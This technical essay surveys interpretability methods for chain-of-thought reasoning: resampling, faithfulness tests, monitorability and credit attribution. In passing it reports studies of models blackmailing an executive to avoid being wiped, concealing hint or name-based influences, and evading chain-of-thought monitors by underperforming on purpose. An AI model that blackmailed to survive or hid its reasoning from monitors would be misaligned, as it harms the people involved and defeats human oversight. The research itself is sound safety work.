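An average chain in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so running 100 rollouts at each sentence takes 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout is as long as the part of the chain it replaces, the average rollout is about 2,100 tokens, and explaining one answer takes roughly 30 million. This is an upper estimate as long as rollouts don't run longer than the original, because the analyst can stop once the answer has settled. Bogdan and colleagues leave out the sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agree. Measuring resilience takes more rollouts, since the analyst has to run another batch each time the idea returns. Macar and colleagues name the computation required as the main limitation of the approach and see it as a tool for offline analysis.

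The table compares three methods on the same average chain, leaving out the tokens of the question.

| Method | Tokens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer after every sentence and read its probability | about 1,400 | What the model would answer if stopped there |
| Delete each sentence once and rescore the recorded text | about 600,000 | How much less likely the recorded text becomes |
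| Resample 100 rollouts at every sentence | about 30 million | How the answers change when the model writes on from there |

The first row uses a figure from *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which gives about 10 tokens for one forced-answer probe on a mathematics problem when the program reuses its stored computation for the text so far.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents the method in the middle row. The method applies leave-one-out deletion to each unit of the question and the chain, measures the effect on every later unit in a single run of the model, and uses linear regression to turn the results into scores. Each token also takes less compute than in resampling, because the model generates no text. On four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the scores were better than two alternatives at predicting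 how edits change the probabilities. But the later text stays fixed, so the method measures something close to a direct effect. Deleting sentence 13 from the base-16 chain would probably do little to the probability of "19 bits", because the whole decimal calculation would still be there.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, still use resampling but try to extract more information from each rollout. They collected 1.77 billion tokens from two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 rollouts for each position and each likely next token. The answer distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with sudden jumps at a few forking points. Most of the jitter in small samples was sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so four times as many rollouts halve the error. Because the distribution changes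 little between jumps, neighbouring positions carry much of the same information. Their method looks for the jumps and averages over neighbouring positions between them.

For the reasoning model that Bigelow and colleagues tested, smoothing made estimates from 5 rollouts per sentence about as good as raw estimates from 25, and estimates from 30 about as good as raw estimates from 93. At 100 rollouts, smoothing helped very little. At the largest forks, where an analyst most needs help, smoothed estimates were slightly worse than raw ones. Bigelow and colleagues also advise against using the method's error bars, because the nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only 48 to 64% of the time. The chains were short, at most 1,536 tokens for the reasoning model, and an AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft of the paper under human direction. I would treat the saving in rollouts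 as real for stretches where the answer probabilities change little, but unproven for long chains.

The spacing between resampled tokens also limits the approach's resolution. Near forks, resampling at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error.

Another way to reduce the number of rollouts is to choose in advance which sentences to test. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of five models with up to 20 billion parameters. The classifiers separated important from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and at most 60% for an outside language model that read only the text. However, they counted a step as important if the model could no longer give the correct answer when forced to answer without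 it. Since forced answers and resampling rank sentences differently, a shortlist made this way could leave out the planning sentences that resampling would find.

A coarse first pass avoids that problem. Cutting at every tenth sentence takes about 1,500 rollouts, and the analyst can then add cuts in the stretches where the distribution changed. This pass can miss two opposite changes that cancel out between cuts. In the base-16 chain, a decline and a recovery occur within eight sentences of each other.

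Macar and colleagues spread their rollouts across many chains when they studied how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants. They generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences across chains. This takes more compute than running 100 rollouts per sentence on one chain, but it measures what a kind of sentence usually does and can detect small effects. Remarks that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" by 1 to 8 percentage points on all eight résumés. With 100 rollouts from a single point in one chain, the standard error alone is about 5 points.

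There is less evidence for the largest models. Macar and colleagues resampled DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 20 chains each, but only in the blackmail scenario, not on mathematics. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) considered that thorough resampling would take too much compute for models of this size, so they used forced answers and internal classifiers on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly need recall, both methods could often predict the final answer from the start of the chain. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the predictions improved gradually as the model reasoned. The evidence for the contrast between planning and calculation therefore still comes from two small models and ten problems.

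### Where resampling goes wrong

**Similar wording, different meaning.** The filter in step 2 uses an embedding model to test whether two sentences mean the same thing. "6 × 4096 = 24576" and "6 × 4096 = 24567" differ only in two swapped digits, and an embedding model may well rate them as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the rollouts in which the model made a slip, which could partly explain why calculations score low in *Thought Anchors*. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) also found that small changes to the first tokens of a chain, such as starting with "To", can switch a model between reasoning straight ahead and backtracking, so two openings with the same meaning can lead to different runs. Reading a few dozen pairs on either side of the threshold is an easy precaution. A threshold set at the median also labels about half of all pairs as different, whatever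 they contain.

If the outcome never varies, for example because the agent issues a refund in every rollout from every cut, each sentence scores zero. The reasoning may still matter, because several sentences may each be enough to produce the refund. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the model's answers varied, and Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B for the résumé study because its decisions varied. An analyst who has to explain a particular incident can't choose the case this way. The remaining options are to change the prompt, for example by removing the memory note, or to pick a target that does vary, such as the size of the refund.

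Resampling can miss rare outcomes. An outcome with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 rollouts. To have a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs once in 1,000 runs, an analyst needs about 3,000 rollouts from a single cut. Rollouts that replace the sentence being tested can also be rare. If the model writes much the same sentence in 95 of 100 rollouts, only five are left to estimate the distribution of outcomes without it. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten such rollouts.

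**Tool calls.** An agent's rollouts can take real actions, unlike rollouts of a mathematics problem, which produce only text. If 80 of 100 rollouts carried out the refund of 60 euros, the test would cost the shop 4,800 euros. Stopping each rollout before its next tool call runs, as in the worked example, is safe and measures the effect on that one action, but not on the rest of the run. To measure the effect on the rest, the analyst needs a simulated order system. Replies recorded from the original run won't be enough, because a sentence that matters is likely to change the agent's requests, and the replies would then no longer match them.

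## Testing whether a stated reason drove the decision

Before it issues the refund, the agent writes that refunds have pleased customers in such cases. That may be the reason for its decision. It could also be a rationalisation of a refund the agent would have issued anyway because of the shop's rule about satisfied customers. The reasoning may also omit something that influenced the decision, such as the customer's name.

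To test whether a stated reason was a cause or a rationalisation, an analyst removes the sentence that states it and resamples what follows until the idea no longer reappears. If the agent then issues refunds less often, the sentence was a cause. If not, it may be a rationalisation or one of several sufficient reasons, which the analyst then has to remove together. When the model leaves a reason out, there is no sentence to remove, so the analyst has to guess what is missing, change it in the prompt and rerun the agent.

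Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. This is separate from whether the sentences in the chain affect the answer themselves. A sentence can make an answer more likely without explaining anything, and a chain can name the right influence in a sentence that has no effect on the answer.

Older tests treat the chain of thought as a whole. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to chains or paraphrased them and checked whether the model's answer changed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the whole chain with "...", or inserts an error that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same after both edits, it probably didn't depend on what the chain said. If the answer changes, the analyst still doesn't know which of the stated reasons mattered.

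### Blackmail and the wish to survive

Macar and colleagues tested a stated motive sentence by sentence, in a scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. The inbox shows that a new executive will wipe Alex at 5 pm and that he is hiding an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to reveal the affair unless he cancels the wipe.

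Macar and colleagues ran the experiment on four open models: two from the Qwen family, Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model labelled the function of each sentence and sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. After about one to four interventions, the models stopped writing anything similar. In the rollouts where the idea never returned, the distribution of responses differed from the original by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no decision balanced at 50%. Planning sentences, such as a decision to send the threatening email, had a larger effect.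 Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also barely changed the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are more like rationalisations than causes.

The scores are well below what sampling noise alone would give with 50 and 100 rollouts. Either the estimates pool many more rollouts, or the outcome hardly varied after many of the cuts. The contrast with planning sentences from the same chains is therefore better evidence than the low scores themselves.

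In this scenario, writing down a wish to survive does little to make blackmail more likely, but that doesn't show that the models had no such aim. The prompt announces the wipe and tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. Both stay in the prompt when the experimenter removes a sentence from the chain of thought. The aim could also influence the decision through the plan, without being stated in a separate sentence. A plan to threaten the executive "unless he cancels the wipe" contains the aim of staying in operation, yet one of the paper's own examples classifies such a sentence as planning.

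Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and point out that their measures are black-box, so the model's internal representations might differ from its text. They still find it suggestive, because a model that reasons about a complicated situation usually has to write its goals down to use them. A more direct test of the motive would change the prompt, for instance by keeping the affair and dropping the wipe. Even that would leave some ambiguity, because a model might resist the wipe to protect the strategy Alex has been following, which the replacement system will abandon, according to the emails.

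### Handwritten and on-policy edits

Macar and colleagues compared handwritten and resampled sentences of doubt or ethical concern in this scenario and in one about whistleblowing. They inserted the sentences at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each chain. They wrote some sentences by hand, took others from a different model or from another run of the same model, and generated the on-policy ones by resampling at the exact insertion position and keeping the candidates with the intended meaning.

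A language model then judged how the tested model reacted to the inserted sentence in the text right after it. The table leaves out the remaining cases, in which the tested model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
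| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| From another run of the same model | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that position | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

Models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. But in the blackmail scenario the plan changed almost equally often, in 65% and 67% of cases, so these local reactions alone would be weak support for on-policy editing. The final outcomes differed much more. Off-policy edits changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while resampled ones eliminated the behaviour for some targets. Local and final effects can differ because a model can change its plan for a few lines and then return to the original one.

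The paper's examples suggest that handwritten sentences have less effect than resampled ones because they don't respond to the preceding text. In one chain, someone inserts "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a passage about the executive's keycard, and the model carries on about the keycard. In another, the model has just speculated that a third person might have the passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." The model then drops the idea and considers writing to the board. The handwritten sentence could appear anywhere, and models tend to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit. An analyst who sees no change after inserting such a sentence may conclude that doubt has no influence on the decision, when only that sentence had no effect.

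The same words in the same place have the same effect on a model whoever wrote them, because the model receives only text. In principle, then, a careful author could write sentences that have as much effect as the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues tried this with an AI agent that could see the probability the model assigned to each token, but the agent's sentences still had less effect. High probability alone evidently isn't enough to make a sentence fit.

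Handwritten text inserted into a model's reasoning can have a strong effect when it gives a direct instruction. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts reasons for leaving something out of an answer. To exclude Einstein, for example, the inserted reason is either hatred of humans or, more plausibly, a claim that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The inserted reasons affect the answers, and the models don't disclose them. This shows that such text can steer a model, but not that similar text steered it in an ordinary run. A handwritten edit with no effect is also weak evidence, because the model may have ignored it.

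### Moving a chain to a prompt without the hint

When the chain never mentions an influence, the analyst can still test whether the influence acts through the text. This is the purpose of Macar and colleagues' transplant test with hinted multiple-choice questions. They chose the chains in three steps:

1. Give R1-Distill-Qwen-14B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without.
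2. Keep 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points.
3. For each, choose by hand one chain that ends in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

Moving each chain to the plain question $x$ and sampling 100 continuations after every sentence $S_i$ gives a curve of probabilities,

$$q_i = P(\text{hinted answer} \mid x, S_1, \ldots, S_i),$$

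which starts at $q_0$, the rate with neither hint nor chain. The rise $q_i - q_0$ is what the first $i$ sentences do without the hint. It usually grows gradually, so the model that takes over the chain evidently doesn't notice anything wrong and backtrack at once. Each biased step must look acceptable on its own.

Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. In their account, the hint biases a series of small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, rather than the model simply adopting the hinted answer and writing a justification for it. As support, they note that hints of this kind leave the model's answer unchanged more than 80% of the time.

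However, the way the chains were selected weakens the test. Any chain that ends in B will lead a model towards B as more of it is added to the prompt, whether or not a hint influenced the writing. The curve therefore shows where the answer became settled in these chains, but not that the hint caused this. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a good control. The frequency of the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, is evidence without this problem because it was measured across the full set of chains, not just the 40 that Macar and colleagues chose. The word appeared 30% less often with the hint.

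Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate the two routes with one equation each. Let $c$ be the chain the model writes for the plain question $x$, $c_h$ the chain it writes for the hinted question $x_h$, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big].$$

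The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the chain of thought is still the one written without it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change when the hint is left out but the chain of thought is the one written with it. The direct effect in the refund example was measured with the text that followed the real note, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these.

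Zaman and Srivastava studied chains that didn't mention the hint, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the hint was a professor's opinion, its indirect effect, through the chain, differed from zero on every model and task. The share of the hint's influence that ran through the chain depended on the type of hint. An answer key in the question's metadata influenced the answer mostly directly. When black squares marked the correct option in the worked examples and the hinted option in the question itself, the influence ran mostly through the chain. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning the chains shifted the model away from the hinted answer.

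The model that checked whether chains mentioned the hint had a poor precision of 36% and recall of 31%, so some of these "silent" chains probably did mention it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on chains without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### A name on a résumé

A bias can influence a decision without being mentioned in the chain of thought, even when the prompt contains no hint. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same résumé under names that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. Reasoning models almost never mention such a bias in their chains of thought, so the researchers compared how much each kind of sentence affected the decision with how often the model wrote it for different names.

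The difference in how often the model wrote a kind of sentence for Black female names and for White male names correlated weakly with that sentence's effect on the decision ($r = 0.25$). The correlation was in the direction of the bias that earlier work had found in the decisions. The name appears to change which qualifications or drawbacks the model mentions, and each can sound like a fair comment. On one résumé, the remark that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate of "yes" by 5.9 percentage points.

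A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, across eight résumés, to the sentences that appeared in the chain. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight. This figure probably overstates the sentences' causal effect because it is based on correlation. For example, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" coincides with a "no" 99% of the time, but resampling shows that its effect is minuscule because the earlier text has already determined the answer. If the regression includes such sentences, it attributes part of the name's effect to them even though they only reflect the bias.

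A sentence's effect also depends on context. The sentence "The job is for a mid-level IT role" lowered the rate of "yes" by 1.6 points on one résumé and raised it by 1.1 points on another. An auditor can find suspicious sentences by comparing names, but has to measure their effect again for each new case.

### How often models leave out an influence

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 research papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model. To test this assumption, researchers usually plant a hint to a wrong answer, keep the runs in which the model switches to that answer, and count how many chains acknowledge the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

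Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint presented as their own earlier answer (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge one presented as an answer key obtained through unauthorised access (79.4%).

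DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement account for the difference. The definition affects the result so much that a faithfulness percentage means little without it. On the same 10,276 responses, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge gave an overall rate of 69.7%, while a combination of keyword rules and three other models gave 82.6%. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9% and the combination gave 97.3%. The keyword rules count any mention of the professor, whereas the judges had to decide whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. The two methods also rank the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

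The result also depends on which part of the output the evaluator reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the thinking nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. Customers of hosted models are closer to that position because they rarely get the raw reasoning.

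Some researchers think these tests are too strict. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people's explanations also leave out influences. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought must compress a computation spread over the whole network, so an omission may only mean the account is incomplete. As evidence, they sample many chains for each question and measure how often at least one mentions the hint. With 16 chains per question and the professor hint, the rate for gemma-3-4b-it was close to 90%.

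That measure can only rise as the number of chains grows. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would give a 90% chance of at least one mention. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but someone investigating an incident has a single chain, which usually won't mention it. The results for metadata and black squares are more informative because extra samples hardly raised the measure in the smaller models, so chance variation between chains can't explain those omissions.

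### Can an incomplete chain still be informative?

An auditor may not need a complete account. Monitorability is the extent to which someone reading the chain of thought can detect the behaviour they are looking for, and a chain can be monitorable even when it misstates the model's reasons. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) illustrates this with an invented chain for a model given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that the multiplication came to it in a dream, then works out 8 * 2 = 16 and 7 + 16 = 23. Although the stated source is false, a reader can see every step of the calculation.

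METR gave models mathematics questions that were too hard for them, together with clues of varying difficulty. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought, only three plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps. A detector given the chain of thought but not the clue caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that didn't use one. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for each correct one. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

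METR's explanation is that a model has to write down what it can't compute in one pass. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) accepts this for tasks that need explicit steps but argues that most reasoning happens inside the network. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* concludes that hidden nudges might produce some harmful behaviour but not complex scheming. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a chain of thought and reach the same answer from it. Frontier models scored highly, but the ratings don't test models that try to evade their monitors.

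More recent evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected on sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

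OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial tests and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning, and suggests that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit METR's explanation. But METR's figures come from 2025 models and may not hold for Astra.

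Resampling works even when the chain is misleading, as long as the influence passes through the text. If a misleading sentence leads the model to grant a refund, removing it will still make refunds rarer. But if the customer's name affects the refund directly, without changing the reasoning, an analyst can edit every sentence of the chain and never find the effect. Changing the name in the prompt would reveal it, provided the analyst thinks to try that. A tendency that comes from training is in neither the prompt nor the chain, so the analyst can't remove it by editing either one.

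There is evidence that models can reach answers without relying on their written chain of thought. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the network's internal values at the positions of the chain and compares how much this damages the answer with the effect of similar replacements elsewhere. In some cases, a plausible chain had almost no specific influence on the answer. Models trained for reasoning tended to depend on their chains more than larger models without such training. A close match between the chain and the model's internal concepts also does not establish that the chain influenced the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found almost no association between this match and the chain's effect on the answer, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on four datasets.

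Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. The experts worry less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until no reasoning steps appear as text. Experimental systems called Coconut and CODI already replace written steps with internal vectors. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies these systems by altering one internal step at a time and measuring how the later steps and the answer change.

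## Tracing an answer back through the reasoning to the prompt

Suppose a model reads a long contract, reasons for two thousand words and answers that the notice period is 60 days. The user wants to know which clause the answer came from. If an analyst scores everything before the answer by its direct influence, the top score will probably go to the model's last line of reasoning, which already contains the 60-day figure. The clause affected the answer through that line and the lines before it, so the clause scores low.

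Resampling avoids this problem, but can take millions of tokens per answer. Another group of methods uses less compute by keeping the recorded text fixed and passing credit backwards through it, from the answer to the reasoning and then to the prompt. These methods all need the raw chain of thought and the probabilities the model assigns to it, and some also need the weights.

### How the reasoning absorbs the credit

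In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how credit for an answer is split between the prompt and the reasoning in Qwen-3 8B. They used a variable-tracking task from RULER, a set of synthetic tests with long prompts. The model has to follow assignments such as X1 = 7 and X2 = X1 that are scattered through filler text. It answered correctly both with and without a chain of thought. When it reasoned first, about 80% of the credit for the answer went to the reasoning and the rest to the prompt. With longer chains, the reasoning's share rose above 90%.

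The prompt's small share of the attribution would matter little if the prompt's tokens were still ranked correctly. To check this, Pan and colleagues ranked only those tokens and measured what percentage of the tokens in the relevant assignments fell in the top 10%. This percentage was 26% when the model answered at once and below 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would average 10%, so the ranking with reasoning was no better than chance.

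These figures come from a single example, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it usually is. The paper also describes the method inconsistently. The main text names AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer, while the appendix says the recovery figures come from deleting text.

The low scores are calculated correctly. Once the reasoning is written, the evidence has little direct effect on the answer, as with the memory note in the refund run. The user with the contract also needs to see how the evidence affected the answer indirectly, through the reasoning.

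### Following every path

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add up the indirect routes with a method they call CAGE. It builds a text attribution graph, whose nodes are pieces of text, usually sentences. (The feature attribution graphs of circuit tracing look similar, but their nodes are patterns inside the network.) For each sentence the model wrote, an existing attribution method scores every earlier sentence, in the prompt and in the reasoning alike. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum. The resulting graph meets two conditions:

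- Edges run only from earlier text to later text that the model generated.
- The weights of the edges into each generated sentence are non-negative and add up to 1.

This invented example has two facts in the prompt and two reasoning steps. Each row shows the sources to which a piece of text is attributed.

| | Fact A | Fact B | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| Step 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
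| Answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Direct scoring uses only the last row and leaves out the reasoning columns. It therefore assigns all of the prompt's credit to fact B and none to fact A, even though step 1 depends almost entirely on fact A.

CAGE passes the credit on. Step 1 already rests on the prompt alone, with 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. Step 2 hands the 0.6 it owes to step 1 back to the facts, which gives A $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$ and B $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$. For the answer,

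$$\text{A}: 0.7 \times 0.64 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.628, \qquad \text{B}: 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.36 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.372.$$

Fact A now has the most credit. More than half of that credit comes from the longest path, through step 1 and then step 2, which contributes $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.378$.

For a whole chain, put the weights in a square matrix $W$ with one row and one column per sentence, where the rows for the prompt are all zero. The entries of $W^2$ add up the paths with one stop on the way, those of $W^3$ the paths with two stops, and so on. The total is

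$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = W(I - W)^{-1}.$$

The sum is finite because edges only run forwards, so no path can be longer than the text. Cutting it short can reverse the ranking of the facts. For example, using only $W + W^2$ would give fact A 0.25 and fact B 0.33, and leave 0.42 of the credit on step 1.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used arithmetic word problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." They measured the percentage of real sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. With deletion as the underlying method, this percentage for Qwen 3 8B rose from 23% with direct scoring to 43% with CAGE. The average relative gain over all methods and models was 40%, but it came mostly from the methods that delete or replace text. Scores for gradient-based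 methods changed much less, and scores were slightly worse with CAGE in three of the 20 comparisons.

That measure rewards evenly spread credit, and passing credit along many paths tends to spread it evenly, so part of the gain may come from the measure itself. The deletion tests don't have this weakness. They mask the highest-ranked prompt sentences first and check how fast the recorded output becomes improbable. CAGE did better than direct scoring in all 120 of these comparisons, by an average of 11 to 16% depending on the set of tests.

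As a side effect, the second condition assigns all of a sentence's credit to earlier text, even when the sentence comes mostly from the model's training. For example, the model might write "a week has seven days" while working out the notice period. The contract doesn't contain this fact, but CAGE still divides the full credit for the sentence among the contract, the question and the earlier reasoning.

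### Scoring a whole span at once

CAGE works on sentences partly because working token by token would take too long. Tracing credit through 5,000 reasoning tokens one by one means running a single-token attribution method 5,000 times. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, handles the whole span at once by reordering a sum.

In each layer, an attention head adds to position $i$ a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions. The contribution from position $j$ is $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, where the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is a single number. The vector $v_j$ is computed from the network's values at position $j$ and is the same whichever later position reads it. The contribution of $j$ to a whole span $S$ is therefore

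$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}.$$

The left side scales a long vector once for every token in the span, whereas the right side adds up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and scales the vector once. For a span of 5,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this replaces about 20 million operations per source token and layer with about 9,000. A longer span still requires more additions, but each one takes so little compute that the total hardly grows.

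FlashTrace then compares this contribution, $Z$, with the sum $Y$ of the network's vectors over the span. The score is

$$\max\big(0,\; \|Y\|_1 - \|Y - Z\|_1\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. It measures how much the span's vector would shrink without the contribution. The method normalises these scores and adds them up over heads and layers.

This shows how much information from a source ends up in the span, which Pan and colleagues distinguish from a causal effect. Because the method sums before comparing, a word that pushes one position up and another down by the same amount adds nothing to the sum and scores zero. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen but saw no harm from it in their tests.

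The recursive part works much as in CAGE. The first pass takes the answer as its target and gives each reasoning token $t$ a score $w_t$. The second pass takes the reasoning as its target and weights each token by that score, so that the steps the answer relied on count most. The shortcut still works, with $\sum_t w_t \alpha_{tj}$ in place of the plain sum. If $\rho_0$ is the share of the credit that landed on the reasoning in the first pass, and $\rho_1$ the share in the second, the prompt's final scores are

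$$w = w^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)}_{\text{prompt}} + \cdots$$

Pan and colleagues normally stop after one extra pass. If scores combine as simply as they do in the table, one extra pass in the two-fact example gives the truncated result, with fact B ahead by 0.33 to 0.25, and fact A moves ahead only after a second. They say one extra pass is enough because more passes didn't improve the results on MorehopQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

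In the paper's own figures, FlashTrace did about as well on these questions without recursion as with it, although the text says that scoring without recursion performs poorly. On RISE, a deletion score for which lower is better, it got 0.127 with no extra pass, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. On a second deletion score, the corresponding results were 0.209, 0.205 and 0.209.

### How fast and how accurate

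FlashTrace is much faster than comparable methods when the target is long. For 5,000 generated tokens after a 100-token prompt, it took under 20 seconds on a machine with five large GPUs. The fastest comparable method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), uses the same kind of vector comparison one token at a time and took over 38 minutes. The gain is much smaller with a long prompt and a short target. On questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7 seconds.

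Tracing credit through the span as a whole is much faster than tracing it token by token, but slightly less accurate. On MorehopQA, Pan and colleagues found that the whole-span method took 0.72 seconds per question and had a RISE score of 0.128 (lower is better), while the token-by-token method took 11.2 seconds and had a score of 0.116.

How FlashTrace compares with older methods is much less settled. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace recovered 51 to 76% of the evidence on variable tracking, while no other method got above 26%. Liang, Wu and colleagues later reran the methods for *DeltaTrace* (2026), using the examples released with FlashTrace, and got very different numbers. The table gives the percentage of evidence tokens found in the top 10% for two versions of the task, one with three parallel chains of two assignments each and one with a single chain of four.

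| Task and source | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short chains, Pan and colleagues | 13.6 | 21.2 | 69.8 |
| Three short chains, Liang and colleagues | 81.2 | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| One longer chain, Pan and colleagues | 25.3 | 22.9 | 75.5 |
| One longer chain, Liang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.5 | 68.3 |

The main difference in procedure seems to be that Pan and colleagues ranked every token in the prompt, while Liang and colleagues ranked only those in the passage that contains the assignments. If the older methods give high scores to the question and the instructions, those tokens would fill the top 10% of the first ranking but be excluded from the second. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the older methods usually put the evidence in roughly the right order even when the model reasons before answering, and the near-random recovery in the single example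 above was not typical. Someone with a contract could then get most of the benefit by attributing the answer directly to the prompt and ranking only the contract's tokens.

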